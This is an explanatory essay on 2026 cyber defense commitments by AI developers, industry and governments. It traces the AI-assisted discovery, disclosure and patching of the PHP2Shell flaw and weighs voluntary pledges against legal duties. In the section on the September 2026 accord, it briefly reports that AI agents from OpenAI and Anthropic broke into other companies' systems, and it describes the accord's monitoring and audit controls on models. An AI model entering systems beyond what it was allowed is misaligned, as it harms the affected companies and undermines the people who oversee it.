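# Collective commitments on cyber defense by AI developers, industry and governments: what they cover and what they leave out

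## How a software flaw is found, reported, fixed and installed

Collective commitments on cyber defense are joint texts and programmes in which AI developers, software and security companies, and governments promise to protect computer systems against attack, or call on others to do so. Many appeared in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding software flaws and attackers could use them for the same purpose. The best known is "A call for collective action on cyber defense", an open letter dated 27 August 2026 that OpenAI hosts and more than 100 organisations signed.

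What collective commitments can achieve depends on ordinary and rather slow work. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. There are seven steps between someone noticing the flaw and a corrected copy running on the last affected computer, and different people carry out most of them. A maintainer looks after an open-source project, often unpaid. An operator is an organisation that runs the systems that need protection, such as a hospital or a water utility. Remediation covers everything that happens after someone confirms the flaw.

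| Step | Who does it | What makes it slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Security researchers, more and more with AI models | Few people know the code well, and an odd spot in it is not yet a proven danger |
| Triage: checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious | The finder's colleagues, then the maintainers or the vendor's security team | Every report costs a person's time, and many are wrong or repeat an earlier one |
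| Private report | The finder, to whoever can write the fix | Each further recipient can prepare, and can also leak |
| Fix | Maintainers or the vendor's developers | A correction may break programs that rely on the old behaviour |
| Release | The project or vendor, then the distributors who repackage it | Many packages must be ready at the same hour |
| Installation | The operator or its hosting company | Waiting for a package, testing it, old versions with no fix |
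| Check | The operator, and researchers who examine the fix again | Version numbers mislead, and a break-in may leave no trace |

### Why one project sits inside thousands of products

Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source software for free, so a programmer who needs to compress a file or encrypt a connection usually takes an existing project, which itself depends on other projects. PHP, for example, is an open-source programming language for websites. According to estimates repeated in Adam and Volz's *What is PHP?* (2026), about 70 per cent of websites and web applications run on it, and many businesses may not realise that theirs do. WordPress and Drupal, on which many governments build their sites, depend on PHP, as does MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia runs on, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). PHP also includes code from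 other projects. In autumn 2026 its developers had to rebuild their Windows packages because these contained a flawed version of Brotli, a compression library, according to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026).

A company that builds PHP into its product inherits PHP's flaws but usually doesn't employ anyone who could fix them. A non-profit, the PHP Foundation, pays some of PHP's developers, but it has only one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, says a small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their free time, which slightly understates this support. OpenSSL, the encryption library in which the Heartbleed flaw was found in 2014, was worse off. It had one full-time developer at the time and received less than 2,000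 dollars a year in donations, according to the French article *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse*.

### Finding the PHP flaw and reporting it

The PHP flaw that alarmed governments on 21 October 2026 had a longer history than the headlines about AI suggested. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces its discovery to a 2024 audit by the security company Quarkslab. The audit was the first outside review of PHP in years and was funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder. While fixing one of the faults Quarkslab had reported, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed that PHP could leave its internal data in an inconsistent state when it ran out of memory. Project members outlined a theoretical attack, but nobody found a way to carry it out, and the project gave priority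 to faults with clearer effects.

Two years later, PHP had joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that uses AI models to search open-source projects for flaws and helps to fix them, and on 30 July 2026 the small American security company Calif began an audit. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the old memory problem to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, reported further ways to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The reports covered two related flaws, both in parts of PHP that are involved in nearly every request to a website.

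Calif needed only days, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the first findings and an unreleased OpenAI model to build the attack. A human still decided where to look, the security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The Foundation had also scanned PHP earlier in the year with Claude Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but it credits the August and September reports with making the danger clear.

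A report is only a claim until somebody checks it. Under Patch the Planet, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*). PHP's security team then does its own triage. Daubois (2026), a member of that team, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. Between 1 July and the middle of October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for each flaw published. AI tools help to group the duplicates, but people make every decision, and they are also needed for other work.

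A confirmed flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue with one record per flaw. The number lets a software vendor, a scanning company and a hospital's IT department be sure they mean the same flaw. The PHP flaws were numbered CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, and together soon became known as PHP2Shell. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

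People who find a flaw normally report it privately to those who can fix it and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The wait is customarily about 90 days. The deadline stops a vendor from ignoring a report, and the secrecy until then keeps the details from attackers. PHP's maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to the release. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* treats the 90-day wait as pointless now that AI agents scan code so quickly, and the PHP dates give this view some support. Secrecy protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw, and here three teams reported it within two weeks of each other. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the wait should be, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

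More people learned of the flaw in stages. Linux distributions, from which most servers get their copy of PHP, received the patches before the release. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, prepared rules to block the attack. OpenAI and its partners also brought in the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the American cyber defense agency CISA and foreign partners. OpenAI has since proposed a plan for such cases, in which early notice would depend on whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers would make the final decision.

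### Writing the fix and releasing it

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* statement of 21 October 2026 credits PHP's maintainers with leading the work on the fix and describes the role of OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare as research, technical support and coordination.

The security team had developed several fixes since 2024, but each risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to crash, or requiring changes from many add-on developers whom nobody could coordinate. The team worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and feared shipping the wrong one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure and blames the way the team made decisions as much as its lack of resources. Money alone would probably not have produced a fix in 2024. It clearly helped in 2026, when several people worked on the problem full time, through weekends and eventually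 around the clock, which the Foundation says it could not have managed without its funding. OpenAI attributed the two months to the major changes that PHP's engine needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

A published fix shows attackers where the mistake was, because they can compare the old code with the new. Everyone who distributes the fix therefore has to release it at the same moment, which for PHP was planned for 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) retells the Foundation's account of how the plan failed. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online, along with wrong release times and severity scores. At 19:30 the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack at work, and copies spread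 even though it deleted the original. At 07:41 on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software images containing the fix, more than six hours before anyone else. The Foundation accused it of disregarding weeks of joint effort, since attackers could now analyze the fix while most users had nothing to install.

The people responsible give a different account. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who had posted the numbers on the forum Hacker News apologised and said a contact had denied there was any embargo. Chainguard's chief, Dan Lorenc, stood by his decision, saying he had talked to several researchers first and had given the fix to the public as well as to his customers. News of the flaw may have leaked before these disclosures. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of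 All Websites*, quotes Amazon's security staff, who found an attempt to use the flaw against one of their decoy servers on 17 October and could not tell how the attacker had learned of it.

### Installing it

At 14:00 UTC on 21 October, the PHP project released a corrected version of each of the four branches it still supported, PHP 8.2 to PHP 8.5. PHP's maintainers cannot install the update themselves because they have no access to the servers that run their software. On shared hosting, the hosting company installs it, and customers can only ask when. Organisations with their own servers must first list every place where they run PHP, as Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised. Many then wait for a distributor's package and test it. Some users did not need to do anything, including customers of WordPress.com, whose owner had already protected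 the sites it hosts.

Old versions of PHP were the larger obstacle. The regular releases covered PHP 8.2 and newer. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* counted 27 per cent of PHP sites on version 7 and 7.7 per cent on version 5, so more than a third were outside the official releases even without counting versions 8.0 and 8.1. Tom's Hardware puts 73 per cent of installations past the end of support, but it describes all of these as running PHP 7, which does not fit the count by Protos. The maintainers published only source patches for versions 7.4 to 8.1, and some distributors adapted the fix for older packages. For the oldest versions, the only fix is a larger upgrade, which can break the site.

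Operators who could not patch in time needed a compensating control, a protective measure for a system that has to stay unpatched. Cloudflare's filter was one. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, it was running about nine hours before the disclosure, including for non-paying customers. The PHP project also listed settings that limited particular lines of attack, but warned that only an update was a complete solution. The crudest control was to switch the system off, which the British, American and Japanese authorities all recommended to operators who could not patch. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Sites run by London's Metropolitan Police, the Dutch parliament and several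 Finnish state services also shut, as did parts of Wikipedia, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed FRED, its public database of economic statistics. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaw. Some sites stayed offline longer because their operators were waiting for a supplier's patch or testing one.

### Checking that it worked

For many teams, the hardest part came after the update. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers proved unreliable, that some servers showed none, and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. Version numbers can mislead because distributors that add a fix to an older package often leave its version number unchanged. OpenAI published a tool that checks which PHP version a server runs, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*. The tool will be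 least useful on servers where the version number is wrong.

An operator also has to check whether anyone broke in before it installed the patch. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the response to computer attacks in Japan, listed signs to look for and warned that finding none does not prove there was no break-in, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*.

A fix can be incomplete. Within days of its October fix, the PHP project disclosed a related flaw that fully patched servers still had. It judged an attack unlikely and left the correction to the next regular release, in November. That release, version 8.5.13, corrected 18 numbered flaws, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Seven of the flaws corrected that month were critical, including an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE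 Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's plan has AI models attack a patch before its release, to look for ways around it. PHP's October fix left a gap, whatever testing of that kind it went through, and operators had to update PHP again within about a month.

### What AI changed in 2026

Finding software flaws now takes less effort. PHP's memory flaw had been fairly safe because turning it into an attack took more skill and patience than anyone had spent on it. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, told *WIRED* that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". In 2026 a small company used AI to turn it into an attack in days. OpenAI expects such finds to increase sharply, and it is unclear how many of them developers will have enough staff to fix. Tom's Hardware argues that the flaws might have stayed harmless without AI. That holds only if attackers never get comparable models, and OpenAI's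 plan for such cases assumes that the tools on general sale may be nearly as capable as the best ones.

Attackers also try to exploit a published flaw very quickly. For the PHP flaw, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that evening. These figures need careful reading, because an attempt takes little effort and the counts do not separate attackers who used AI from those who copied an exploit off the internet. A day after the release, the risk-intelligence company Dataminr still saw only scanning and exploits that did not work. Three weeks on, ITPro reported a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and some experts thought the alarm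 was overblown.

Attackers were already this fast before the models of 2026. The PHP project patched a different flaw, which affected Windows servers, on 7 June 2024. A security company published a working demonstration the next day, and a ransomware group was using the flaw less than 48 hours after the patch, according to CNews' *Исправленная «дыра» в PHP внезапно стала предметом массовой эксплуатации* (2025). Mass attacks came only in January and February 2025, more than half a year after the fix, and attackers still found servers without it.

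## Calls, pledges, programmes and legal duties

The people who repaired PHP could draw on money and staff that were already in place. Joint texts on cyber defense often contain much weaker commitments than that, and a single page can mix several kinds, which makes it hard to tell what the signers have agreed to do.

A call, such as the August letter, is a public text about what others, or everyone, should do. It does not bind the signer to any particular act. A pledge is a signer's voluntary, public promise to do a stated thing. A programme is an activity that already has staff or money, with participants and outputs. A legal duty binds people or organisations whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can act against those who ignore it. Five questions help tell these apart: who is bound, to do what, by when, with what resources, and who checks.

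A call such as "Defenders need funding" names no payer, sum or date, so any company could sign it and nothing that happened later could show that a signer had failed. A pledge is specific enough to check. If a made-up company signed the sentence "Northbank Software will pay two million dollars to the maintainers of the Lumen library by 30 June", anyone could ask the maintainers on 1 July whether the money had arrived. If it hadn't, Northbank would have broken its pledge. Many real sentences fall between the two. "Northbank is committed to supporting defenders" names a company and sounds like a promise, but in practice it is a signed call, because Northbank could do almost anything, or nothing, and still claim to have kept it.

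A programme may involve no promise. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched Akrites, whose founding members supply engineers and money to a shared team that handles flaws in critical open-source software. Outsiders can count the engineers and the fixes, but they have no assurance that either will continue next year unless the members have also promised to stay.

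Legal duties can be weaker than the name suggests. In September 2022 the White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software producer, before using its software, that it followed a set of secure development practices, so producers vouched for themselves. OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, though agencies may still ask for the statement (Brown, 2026, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach*). According to Mondaq's *Software De-Simplified*, OMB considered the paperwork "unproven and burdensome" and thought it had put compliance ahead of real spending on security. The requirement had been one of the few on security that applied to contractors across all federal agencies.

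Here are the answers to the five questions for that duty and for three voluntary American texts.

| Text | Who is bound | To do what | By when | With what resources | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal software attestation, 2022 to January 2026 | Federal agencies, and through them their software suppliers | Obtain a signed statement on how the supplier develops software | Before the agency uses the software | The supplier's own | The supplier vouches for itself |
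| White House commitments on AI, July 2023 | Seven AI companies, 16 by July 2024 | Eight undertakings on safety, security and public trust | At once, until regulation covers the same ground | Each company's own | Nobody |
| Secure by Design pledge, May 2024 | 68 software companies at first, more than 250 later | Show measurable progress on seven goals | One year from signing | Each company's own | CISA collects reports but does not verify them |
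| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI and chip companies | Set up four layers of controls and audits for their own models | No date | Each company's own | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |

### A promise not to attack

The founding commitment of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies that dates from 2018, is the oldest voluntary text in this field and the hardest to test. The group describes the commitment as opposing cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises and protecting all customers everywhere. It includes a "no offense" principle, under which member companies defend their users and cooperate with the authorities but do not attack anyone or retaliate against attackers.

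A company that never planned to attack anybody can easily keep that promise, which requires no budget or deadline. A breach would probably stay secret, and would be hard for outsiders to recognise. In a statement about governments' growing use of offensive operations, the group accepts that companies may give technical help when a government disrupts attackers' systems under clear legal authority, but objects to companies striking back on their own. Someone who learned that a member had helped to disable a criminal server would therefore need to know the legal basis before calling it a breach.

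The statement gives no figures on how well members have kept the commitment. Most of its concrete requests are for governments to keep offensive operations exceptional, prosecute criminals more consistently and support coordinated disclosure. The group that began with a pledge therefore now also issues calls. The statement also argues that anyone who wants to hack back needs a stock of unfixed flaws, and so has a reason not to report them.

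### Scoring sixteen AI companies

The White House commitments of 2023 are easier to assess because researchers have already tried to do so. Seven AI companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Cyber defense is a small part of the text. Two of the eight commitments concern the signers' own systems: protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. The last commitment touches on defending others, listing "combating cyber threats" with climate change and early cancer detection as examples of what AI research might help with.

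Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. One is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, and gave a point only if a document showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which left unclear what counted as meeting them.

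The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

The companies' compliance depended heavily on how much was required of them. All 16 met the requirement to join a forum for sharing information, since membership of one government-run consortium was enough. Nine got the point for sharing information with other companies beyond what they published, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got it for sharing with the government. On rewards for outsiders who report flaws, the average score was 34 per cent and eight companies scored nothing. Salesforce, for instance, received no point for citing its existing reward scheme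 because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives two different averages: 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the detailed table. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which is listed with no points in the introduction but has full marks in the table. One company can move the average by six points because each figure is based on so few observations.

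A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which does not prove that a company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each indicator on weights, at least one company met it publicly. A high score is also weak evidence of the pledge's effect, because a company may have done the same without signing. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them.

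Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, fit each company's place in the industry, and include public reports, for example six months after signing. These recommendations cover who promises what and who checks, but they deal much less with resources. Resources matter more when a company promises to fix other people's software than when it promises to test its own model.

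### Seven goals in one year

CISA's Secure by Design pledge came closer to addressing all five questions than either of the earlier texts. The agency began the wider campaign in April 2023 to shift the burden of security from users to software makers through persuasion rather than regulation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency originally planned firmer commitments for the pledge, but industry executives pushed back.

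In the version signed on 8 May 2024, 68 companies promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year of signing. They were to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), reduce default passwords, cut down whole classes of flaws, and get more customers to install patches. They were also to publish a policy for people who report flaws, put fuller data into the public record of each flaw, and give customers better evidence for tracing a break-in. The goals are specific, but the pledge set no threshold for progress. Okta, which sells login systems, said that 91 per cent of its customers' administrators already used multi-factor authentication, so a rise to 92 per cent would have counted as progress by the letter of the pledge.

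By autumn 2024 the pledge had 248 signers. Jack Cable, who helped to lead the work at CISA, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that "maybe 15 or so" had published concrete reports of measurable progress. The first signers were only halfway through their year, and he called the reports better than expected. CISA also ran a small programme alongside the pledge, with monthly meetings where signers presented their work in confidence to around 150 people.

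Several large signers described changes they had made in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Amazon Web Services had started requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, and since April 2024 nearly 700,000 of its customers had enrolled for the first time. The security equipment maker Fortinet had switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and reported a measurable rise in patching, though the article gives no figure. Microsoft had begun publishing records for critical flaws in its cloud services, which went beyond the pledge.

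It is harder to tell how much of this the pledge caused. Amazon's count starts a month before the pledge existed, and its security chief, Chris Betz, said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed. Fortinet had met several of the goals before signing, and Sophos, another security company, had already made multi-factor authentication compulsory for all its users. Okta is perhaps the clearest example of the pledge having an effect. In making the commitment, it found exceptions to its own default settings that it then planned to close.

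The pledge's weak point was verification. Anyone can look up whether a company has a reporting policy and complete flaw records. But Cable said there wasn't necessarily a single source of data on default passwords or classes of flaws, so CISA would have to rely on what companies published. He did not want CISA to both convene and judge the pledge, so the agency planned to have a civil-society organisation assess progress independently. CISA also planned to publish its own reports.

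The page of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* contained neither in June 2025, a month after the first deadline. It listed ten companies, mostly with links to their own announcements, and carried a notice that CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* had listed 267 companies the previous November. More than ten had probably acted on the pledge, since Okta and Sophos had both described their progress to The Record and neither was on the page. But Cable had said that CISA would leave laggards on the list of signers, so that the absence of a report would expose them. Because the page was so incomplete, a customer could not tell a company that had done nothing from one whose report CISA had not linked.

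By then the people who ran the pledge had gone. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures in April 2025, weeks before the first deadline. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that by May 2026 staff cuts had weakened CISA and companies were no longer sure whom to share threat information with.

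The campaign survives in name. A CISA official cited it in July 2026, when the agency and four partners published guidance on how companies should receive flaw reports, according to *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026). The list of signers had grown to 367 by that month, if *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), from the security company Bright Defense, is correct. The list gained 100 names while its organisers were leaving, which suggests that the pledge requires little of the signers. Lord and Zabierek have since founded their own software safety organisation to take the work further, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

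### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On the same day Trump ordered the government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all these measures.

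The accord treats cybersecurity as a danger posed by the signers' own models. The companies are to control what their models can do in this field, as in biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* does not mention flaws in other people's software, access to models for defenders, or money for repairs. The part about hacking still helps defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a company that prevents such break-ins removes one source of attacks.

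The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It improves on the 2023 commitments in who checks compliance, because each signer accepts an outside auditor. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, so the public will learn little beyond the fact that an audit took place unless the company publishes the findings.

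Membership was also narrower than in 2023. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, and so did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. All three companies had signed the earlier commitments.

### The case for voluntary texts and the case against

For American software security, a voluntary pledge took only three months less to produce than a government rule. Supporters of voluntary texts cite speed as their first advantage, since companies can quickly sign what a legislature would debate for years. But the rule on signed statements came 16 months after an executive order in May 2021, and CISA's pledge came 13 months after the start of its campaign. A pledge's wording also has to be negotiated if companies are to sign it. After signing, companies still have to carry out the commitments, and for most of the 2024 signers it was impossible to see what they had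 achieved by the deadline.

A better argument for voluntary texts is that companies from anywhere can join and choose how to meet the goals, while a government can bind only those under its jurisdiction. Carl Windsor, Fortinet's security chief, liked the CISA pledge because its goals were realistic for small firms and still left the largest ones room to improve. The drawback is that the goals must be low enough for everyone to accept, and some of the best-known signers had met several of them before signing. The companies with the worst security also have the least reason to join. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told The Record that the signers were "a very small fraction of developers in the world".

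CISA promoted the pledge as a way to change what customers expect. It compared its campaign to those that taught Americans how to judge a car's safety features, and hoped buyers would learn to question software vendors in the same way. Norms that spread like this can later become rules. The companies that made commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the signers of the 2026 accord accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

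So far the American record gives this hope little support. The software trade group BSA asked the White House in March 2025 to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", and OMB then dropped a binding rule. Voluntary texts did prove more durable in one respect, since the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but nobody undid the companies' 2023 commitments.

Germany offers a comparison on one of the pledge's seven goals, a channel for reporting flaws. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) studied the 40 large companies in the DAX, the main German share index. It found such a channel at 20 of them in 2023 and at 37 by January 2025, when new EU rules on cybersecurity were on the way. The timing suggests the rules may have played a part, but the count does not show why the companies acted, and seven of the 17 newcomers had only put a contact file on their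 website, with no programme behind it. The increase does show that companies can set up a reporting channel quickly once they want to.

Critics object above all that nobody is penalized for breaking a voluntary promise. Defenders reply that customers can penalize vendors that do. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, Jason Kikta of the software company Automox, which signed the pledge, praised it as "an objective mechanism" for finding out which vendors act responsibly. That would be a good reply if somebody checked whether vendors kept their promises, but CISA did not. Each buyer therefore has to request evidence from each vendor and judge it alone, which a large bank can do but a small water utility probably can't. Legal duties need checking too, and OMB's rule had the same gap because suppliers certified their own compliance.

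Companies' record on the 2023 commitments supports the complaint that they deliver selectively. Every signer joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government. Partial delivery is better than none, and a study of public documents misses what companies do quietly. But it is a problem when a company uses the part it has delivered as evidence that it has delivered the whole. Meta, for example, counted published material about its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information, and Wang and colleagues disagreed because that commitment required more than publication.

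The most serious criticism of voluntary commitments is that they take the place of law. A government that has just secured public pledges has less reason to legislate, and the pledges can create what Wang and colleagues call the illusion of significant action. Whether this happened in the United States depends on what would have happened without the pledges. In 2025 and 2026 the administration was withdrawing requirements for software suppliers, so the realistic alternative to a voluntary text was often no text at all. The criticism is stronger for 2023 and 2024, because the Biden administration wanted to move responsibility onto software makers and chose to do so through a pledge. Companies resisted even the pledge as regulation in disguise, which suggests that they would have fought a binding version much harder. Their resistance also means that the pledge did not earn the goodwill that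 might have justified making it voluntary.

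## What the collective letters of 2026 say and do not say

OpenAI's August letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, does not commit its signers to do anything. It consists of a warning, three principles and a list of tasks for four groups, under the line "Here's what we think needs to happen next". Organisations that agreed could submit their names, and OpenAI listed the ones it approved. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* calls the letter a pledge, but the signers only state what they and everybody else should do. CISA's earlier Secure by Design pledge, which some of the same companies signed, including Okta, Sophos, Fortinet and Microsoft, gave its signers a year to show progress on seven goals.

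### The warning and the three principles

The signers expect attacks that use AI to become far more common and more sophisticated within months, as models around the world improve. They name hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet as being at risk. The same progress helps defenders repair weaknesses that have built up over years, and the signers call the time left for this work the "defenders' window". Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers get a model that can find it too.

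The first principle is that present security practice won't be enough. The signers list old bugs, excessive permissions, unpatched software and weak authentication, and say that security teams have long had too few resources, above all in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. Few people in the field would dispute this, and most of it was true before AI. The second principle is to give more defenders AI models that are good at security work, and to share tools and verified fixes so that one organisation's effort protects many others.

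The third principle calls for a worldwide response. The signers write that cyber capabilities are advancing everywhere and that this can be good on balance because "no single company should control the future". On this view better defense is the answer to better models, and the letter does not ask for model development to be slowed or limited. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), however, mentions recent statements in which AI labs urged governments to regulate them and slow the pace.

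The letter gives no evidence for its forecast, and its signers ask others to share information about attackers but share none themselves. A critic on the security blog flyingpenguin points out that several signers had plenty to share. The network equipment maker F5, for example, disclosed in October 2025 that a state-backed attacker had gained lasting access to one of its development environments and taken source code.

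Some evidence for the forecast was available elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) cites an advisory of 18 August from the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA and the FBI. The agencies had found attackers using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a type of Siemens controller that runs machinery in water utilities and factories. The article also cites the security company CrowdStrike, a signer, which found that attackers were using 88 per cent of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike's figure supports the forecast less well than the advisory does, because attackers sometimes moved that fast before they had such models, as they did with the PHP flaw of June 2024.

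OpenAI and Calif, which also signed, had further evidence that they couldn't publish because any hint of it would have helped attackers. They had reported the PHP2Shell flaw to PHP's maintainers on 11 August, 16 days before the letter came out. That may explain some of the letter's urgency, although readers in August couldn't have known about it.

### What the signers ask of each group

The table gives the main requests and answers three of the five questions for each group: by when, with what resources, and who checks.

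| Group | Main requests | By when | Resources | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defense like an incident that outranks all but critical business; fix the highest-risk weaknesses; demand more of what it buys, builds and deploys, including AI-written code; use compensating controls where it cannot patch | "Immediate", no date | Its own; cheap AI models for broad coverage, the best ones for the hardest problems | The organisation itself |
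| Cybersecurity companies and technology partners | Test defenses continuously against the abilities of the best models; help operators of critical infrastructure to install tools and verify fixes; work with their suppliers on patches and interim advice; share information about attackers | "Now" for closing gaps, no date | Hands-on help, no amount | Nobody named, though the signers propose three measures |
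| Governments | Coordinate defense at every level; fund it, starting with essential services that lack staff or money; speed up trusted access; give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI tools and authorised testing; "impose costs on attackers" | "Expedite" for trusted access, no date | Public money, no amount | Nobody named |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide access to models, funding, training and hands-on help; build monitoring tools; make the actions of AI agents traceable to someone accountable; invest in testing, private disclosure and verified fixes | None | "Significant funding", no amount | Nobody named |

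None of the texts in the table binds anyone. The frontier AI companies come closest to being bound, because four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) signed a text that describes their own duties. They agreed in public that developers should provide significant funding, so they would find it awkward to argue later that developers need not. But a company that provides none would not be breaking a promise, because none of the four promised to provide any.

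The requests vary a good deal, and the advice to every organisation is the most practical. A security chief could act immediately on the sentence about compensating controls, and the suggestion to use cheaper models for routine scanning and expensive ones for difficult cases is sensible budgeting. The request to "raise your security standards" is vague by comparison, because the signers name no standard. CISA's pledge at least named the practices to change.

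The August letter's request to "impose costs on attackers" is perhaps its least clear. It could mean arrests, sanctions, or government hackers disabling criminals' servers. A company that favours prosecution and one that favours striking back could both sign the letter without noticing that they disagree.

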